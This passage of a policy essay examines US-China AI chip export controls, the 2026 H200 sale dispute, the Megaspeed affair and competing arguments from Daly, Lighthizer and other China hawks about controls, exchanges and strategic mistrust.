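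Official channels are fragile too. Chinese and American officials held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Daly said in January 2025 that China was not yet willing to begin the stability talks he wanted.

In these statements, Daly did not answer the common objection that exchanges leak technology, and he did not address it at length until his Senate testimony in 2026. If anything, his point about lopsided exchanges strengthens the objection, because Chinese students in American laboratories are the people critics worry about. He most wanted Americans to learn Chinese and live in China, and officials to talk about weapons, neither of which gives away much technology. That partly answers the objection, but it doesn't settle what to do about a Chinese doctoral student who works on chip design.

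### AI and strategic mistrust

Chip controls and contact both relate to *strategic mistrust*, each government's belief that the other's long-term aims threaten it, whatever the other says. AI makes this worse because its capabilities are hard to verify, which makes a promise not to build a particular military system difficult to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but a trained AI model is a set of files that people can copy and hide, and a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. Even an inspector with access to a model might not find everything it can do.

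Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to pick out targets, and China has a national policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces. Yelena Biberman, a political scientist, described a similar problem with biotechnology in the volume that Daly introduced. She considered whether China's work was purely peaceful, also defensive, or offensive as well. China's capabilities were compatible with more than one of these possibilities, and she found too little public information to establish the full scope of its intentions.

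A government in that position has reason to plan for the worst case, which is the habit Daly criticized. If Washington then restricts chips, Beijing can take this as proof that the United States wants to hold China back, and work harder on technology that Washington cannot see or control. That gives Washington more reason to worry.

Daly did not make this argument himself, and he said little about AI in these years. In his conversation with Kuo, he treated AI mainly as a benefit that the controls withhold from Chinese people, not as a danger. When the Wilson Center's interviewer asked him in November 2024 about Chinese opportunities in AI and climate technology, he talked only about climate technology. *One Mountain, Two Tigers* does not mention AI, even among its subjects for talks.

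Kissinger said much more about the subject. In October 2023, a month before his death, he and the political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI could threaten humanity and that the United States and China should begin talks on limiting its dangers. Daly told The Wire China that the institute neither reported to Kissinger nor took direction from him, so Kissinger's views are not evidence of Daly's.

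The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold official AI talks and met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), which calls the results modest. The most important result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily check that the other is keeping this promise, though both have strong reasons of their own to keep it.

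Unofficial talks had started much earlier. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought American and Chinese experts together since October 2019, as the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl explained at a public event (Brookings (2025)). Such meetings let experts work out ideas before officials are ready to discuss them, although the timing does not prove that the talks led to the nuclear agreement. The talks have not removed the suspicion either. The Tsinghua center later wrote that both governments increasingly treated AI safety as a strategic issue, but that "growing strategic mistrust" had accompanied this shared view.

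## 2025 to 2026: Daly and the China hawks as chip policy shifted

Daly left the Wilson Center in 2025, shortly before the United States began to loosen its chip policy. By January 2026 the Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than the 2022 controls allowed. China hawks now had to argue against a Republican administration that was relaxing the rules.

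### Daly's work at Maryland

The Carnegie Corporation funds the main project of Daly's new program, a fellowship for rising American scholars of China. The fellowship addresses a worry he raised in 2024 about whether enough able people would enter the field. According to the University of Maryland, he also leads international dialogues and is a director of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit that organizes exchanges.

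The university's list of Daly's publications includes work with Matthew Turpin, who handled China policy on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. The University of Maryland's *China and the United States Program* also lists a piece Daly wrote with Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, and Orville Schell of the Asia Society. Diamond and Schell had edited a well-known 2018 report on Chinese influence in American institutions. None of these co-authors simply wants the old policy of engagement back, though their views are weak evidence of what Daly thinks.

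Daly set out his principles on chip controls mostly in 2023, so applying them to the events of 2026 is a matter of inference.

### How chip policy moved in 2026

Trump visited Beijing on May 14 and 15. Reports at the time said about ten Chinese technology companies would be able to buy the H200. In a set of reactions published by ACF, an institute at Johns Hopkins University, Jack Shanahan wrote that he had seen no concrete evidence of any sale or delivery.

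The delay was on the Chinese side. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the analyst Lizzi Lee said that China's top AI companies wanted the chips, but Beijing had slowed earlier purchases while officials debated whether buying would deepen dependence on the United States. Pak (2026) wrote in *How Jensen Huang's return as NVIDIA's CEO is going over in China* that in late November Beijing was still weighing whether it wanted Nvidia's chips at all.

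The two governments also returned to AI safety. After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would discuss "AI guardrails," meaning ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. They launched an official AI dialogue when Xi came to the White House on September 24, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Three days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* judged that the leaders had made no headway on regulating AI.

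In November the policy tightened abruptly. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, recounts how leaks exposed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, an executive at the Singapore company Megaspeed. American investigators suspected Megaspeed of supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, and the leaks described her as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Jensen Huang disputes that. He resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

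Amid the scandal, the Commerce Department issued its biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent American chips in data centers outside China. It also required licenses for five more countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. The department separately put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. On December 3, senators of both parties questioned Huang about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

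### The hawks' case

The broadest version of the argument is older than the H200 dispute. Robert Lighthizer, trade representative in Trump's first term, told a House committee in *The United States Needs to Strategically Decouple from China* that all companies in China, private or state-owned, exist to serve the government's economic plans, so ordinary trade with them builds Chinese power. He cited more than $1 trillion in subsidies and other support for ten advanced industries, and China's lead in commercial ships, batteries and critical minerals.

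His most detailed example was Westinghouse. To enter China's nuclear power market in the early 2000s, the company had to form a joint venture with a state-owned firm and hand over thousands of documents on reactor design. Chinese military hackers stole more in 2010, and within a decade of the deal the state-owned firm had unveiled its own reactor. Lighthizer wanted Congress to impose tariffs immediately, decouple the two economies in strategic areas and rebuild American industry.

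Lighthizer's example supports his claim about technology better than his trade figures support his claim about wealth. The United States bought $6.1 trillion more in goods from China than it sold there between 2001 and 2022, and he called this a direct transfer to China. But Americans received the goods in return, and the total does not show how much of the money paid for military or technological power.

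Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, made a narrower argument to the House's China committee in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reported that he wanted Congress to "hold the line on export controls and close the loopholes." He compared selling China the best AI chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race. His comparison assumes that China cannot get good enough chips without American help, but that is the point in dispute, and the Soviets built their own rockets. His warning about loopholes looked stronger after the Megaspeed revelations.

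The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, addressed the H200. Its witness told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14 that China had good engineers, data, electricity and AI applications, and that its shortage of advanced chips was the main thing keeping it from overtaking the United States. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) draws much of its evidence from China. A leading AI scientist at Alibaba had just said that, because of the shortage, there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tencent's chief scientist said production capacity was the main bottleneck.

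The witness also quoted Chris McGuire, a former American official, who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Chinese AI executives have some reason to stress the shortage, since it helps them ask for subsidies or imports, but McGuire based his estimate on Huawei's own product plans. FDD's witness wanted Congress to reverse the H200 decision by law and stop China from renting or smuggling computing power, and wanted Japan and the Netherlands to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines.

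### What China wants and whether either side can win

Daly agrees with much of Lighthizer's description of the Chinese economy. In 2014, while discussing an indictment that listed Westinghouse among the victims of hacking, he argued that the Party treats the prosperity of state companies as a matter of state security. He has also warned about "techno-totalitarianism," which is close to FDD's language about an axis of totalitarian regimes.

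Lighthizer and Daly disagree about how much of China the Party represents. Lighthizer treats the whole economy as an instrument of the Party. Daly thinks it is natural for a country with China's history to want influence, and that Chinese liberals and internationalists still matter even though Xi has sidelined them. If he is right, measures that hurt ordinary Chinese people may alienate those who could one day change the country's course. The Chinese government is itself divided over the H200, but both camps want a stronger China, so their dispute is little reason to hope for a more liberal one.

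All three hawks also draw on the first Cold War. Lighthizer thought the United States might have lost it if it had sent the Soviet Union as much money as it sends China. FDD's witness recalled Ronald Reagan's missile defense program, which alarmed Moscow, and suggested letting Beijing spend hundreds of billions of dollars only to stay in second place. Daly also calls the rivalry a cold war, but he doubted that either country could win it. FDD's witness spoke of winning without explaining what would end the contest. China would still be competing if it stayed second for decades, so the advice resembles Daly's "play for time," though the witness showed less interest in what the two governments might negotiate meanwhile.

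Some hawks now believe the technology race may have a finish line. Rhodium Group associates the AI company Anthropic and many technology hawks with the argument that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help. On this view, the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, and it can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Others, including Jensen Huang, see self-improving AI as a normal step in the technology's development.

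The most serious challenge to Daly's way of thinking about the rivalry is the possibility, which nobody has yet shown to be real, that a lead of a year or two could settle the contest for good. Daly valued delay because governments and their interests can change. But if a short lead were decisive, delay would favor whoever was ahead, and a chip sale that shortened the lead would be hard to undo.

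### What controls and contact are worth

In 2023 Daly called the logic of the chip controls "expansive," and the November 2026 rule fits that description. The controls had begun with chip sales and now extended to renting computing power in other countries. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a similar argument in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He thinks the United States cannot control computing power without bringing more and more of the digital economy under the rules. The hawks would accept this, since FDD's witness had asked Congress to close the rental loophole and they think the lead justifies this.

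Daly himself has praised a targeted control, crediting the Entity List with restraining Huawei. The company's later record suggests that such a measure can slow a company without stopping it. Seven years after the listing, Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, but by McGuire's figures it is well behind Nvidia and falling further behind.

FDD's witness is in some ways closer to Daly than to Lighthizer on why China has advanced. Lighthizer stressed theft, forced technology transfer and subsidies. Daly gave more weight to investment and talent, and FDD's list of Chinese strengths also begins with engineers, many of whom trained in the United States.

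The sharpest difference is over universities. Lighthizer cited Harbin Engineering University, which advertises its work for the Chinese navy and had signed cooperation agreements with the nuclear engineering departments of two American public universities. Such cooperation is legal, so Daly's argument that the courts have convicted no one at a university of spying for China does not address it. His 2015 proposal to publish such agreements would at least have let outsiders object.

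Yet FDD's case against the H200 depends on knowing what Chinese scientists and officials say to each other. Its witness quoted remarks from a conference at Tsinghua University and an interview in Chinese state media. This supports Daly's demand for more Americans who know Chinese and can judge which speakers matter. Anyone who reads Chinese can follow such remarks from Washington, though, so they don't prove the value of exchanges.

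Official talks on AI need not conflict with export controls either. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Carnegie Endowment researcher Scott Singer explained why the 2024 meeting in Geneva had disappointed. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Singer proposed narrow talks on how to test models for dangerous abilities and rejected any deal that traded chips for safety promises. Daly's *One Mountain, Two Tigers* similarly combines deterrence with arms talks, though it does not apply this approach to AI.

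### Should the United States sell China the H200?

The best argument against selling processors to China is that it would give the country the one important thing it lacks. A processor sold to an internet company could later help design weapons or run surveillance. The United States would also gain little lasting influence. FDD's witness quoted Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association, who said in January that imports were meant to help China catch up and that its determination to innovate independently would not change.

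Supporters of sales reply that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese AI companies prefer Nvidia's products for some work, and every H200 they buy is an order that Huawei does not get. Sales also bring in revenue for American research and leave Washington with something to withhold in a later crisis. Beijing's hesitation supports this view, since its officials would have little reason to delay purchases if they thought China could not become dependent on American chips. But the same hesitation means Beijing may never allow enough imports for that dependence to become useful.

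Mueller goes further and argues that the controls are creating the rival that Washington fears. He points to a $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024. FDD's witness cited similar spending as a sign of desperation, including nearly $70 billion set aside in December 2025. But the witness also put Chinese support for the industry since 2014 at about $145 billion. That support began eight years before the controls on AI chips, so the controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have sped it up.

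Rhodium Group has estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under two policies. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent computing power from the large American cloud providers. The stricter one would enforce the restrictions on rental and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses.

| American policy | If Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
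|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in both cases, but much more if Chinese chipmaking stays weak, so chipmaking machines matter at least as much as the chips themselves. The estimate also matters for Mueller's argument. If Chinese chipmaking grew quickly because of strict controls, and would have grown slowly without them, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and the controls would have gained nothing by then. They would still have widened the gap earlier, because Rhodium expects strict enforcement to double it in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. These projections combine H200 sales with other measures, so they don't isolate the effect of selling that chip.

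Smuggling has already weakened the controls. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The figure comes from the commercial tracking model of their research firm, SemiAnalysis. That is a large quantity, but buyers would be unlikely to go to such trouble if Chinese chips were good enough.

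There is fairly strong evidence that the controls limit China's computing power, but weaker evidence that they hold back Chinese AI by a similar amount. Singer expected Chinese models to soon match American ones that had found security flaws experts had missed for decades, and Daly told the Senate that the two countries were "neck-and-neck" in AI. A country can be far behind in chips and only a little behind in what its best models can do. The chip shortage may do more to limit how many people and companies can use those models at once.

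Daly's principles support arguments both for and against selling the H200. His test of mortal danger counts against a complete ban, since he doubted that the Chinese threat was existential. But refusing to sell a chip is a clear case of declining to help, which he distinguished from doing harm. This suggests he could accept a refusal to sell the H200 more easily than the November rule, which also restricts what companies in other countries may offer China. His position would probably depend on whether he accepts the new argument about self-improving AI, which, if correct, would make the danger mortal.
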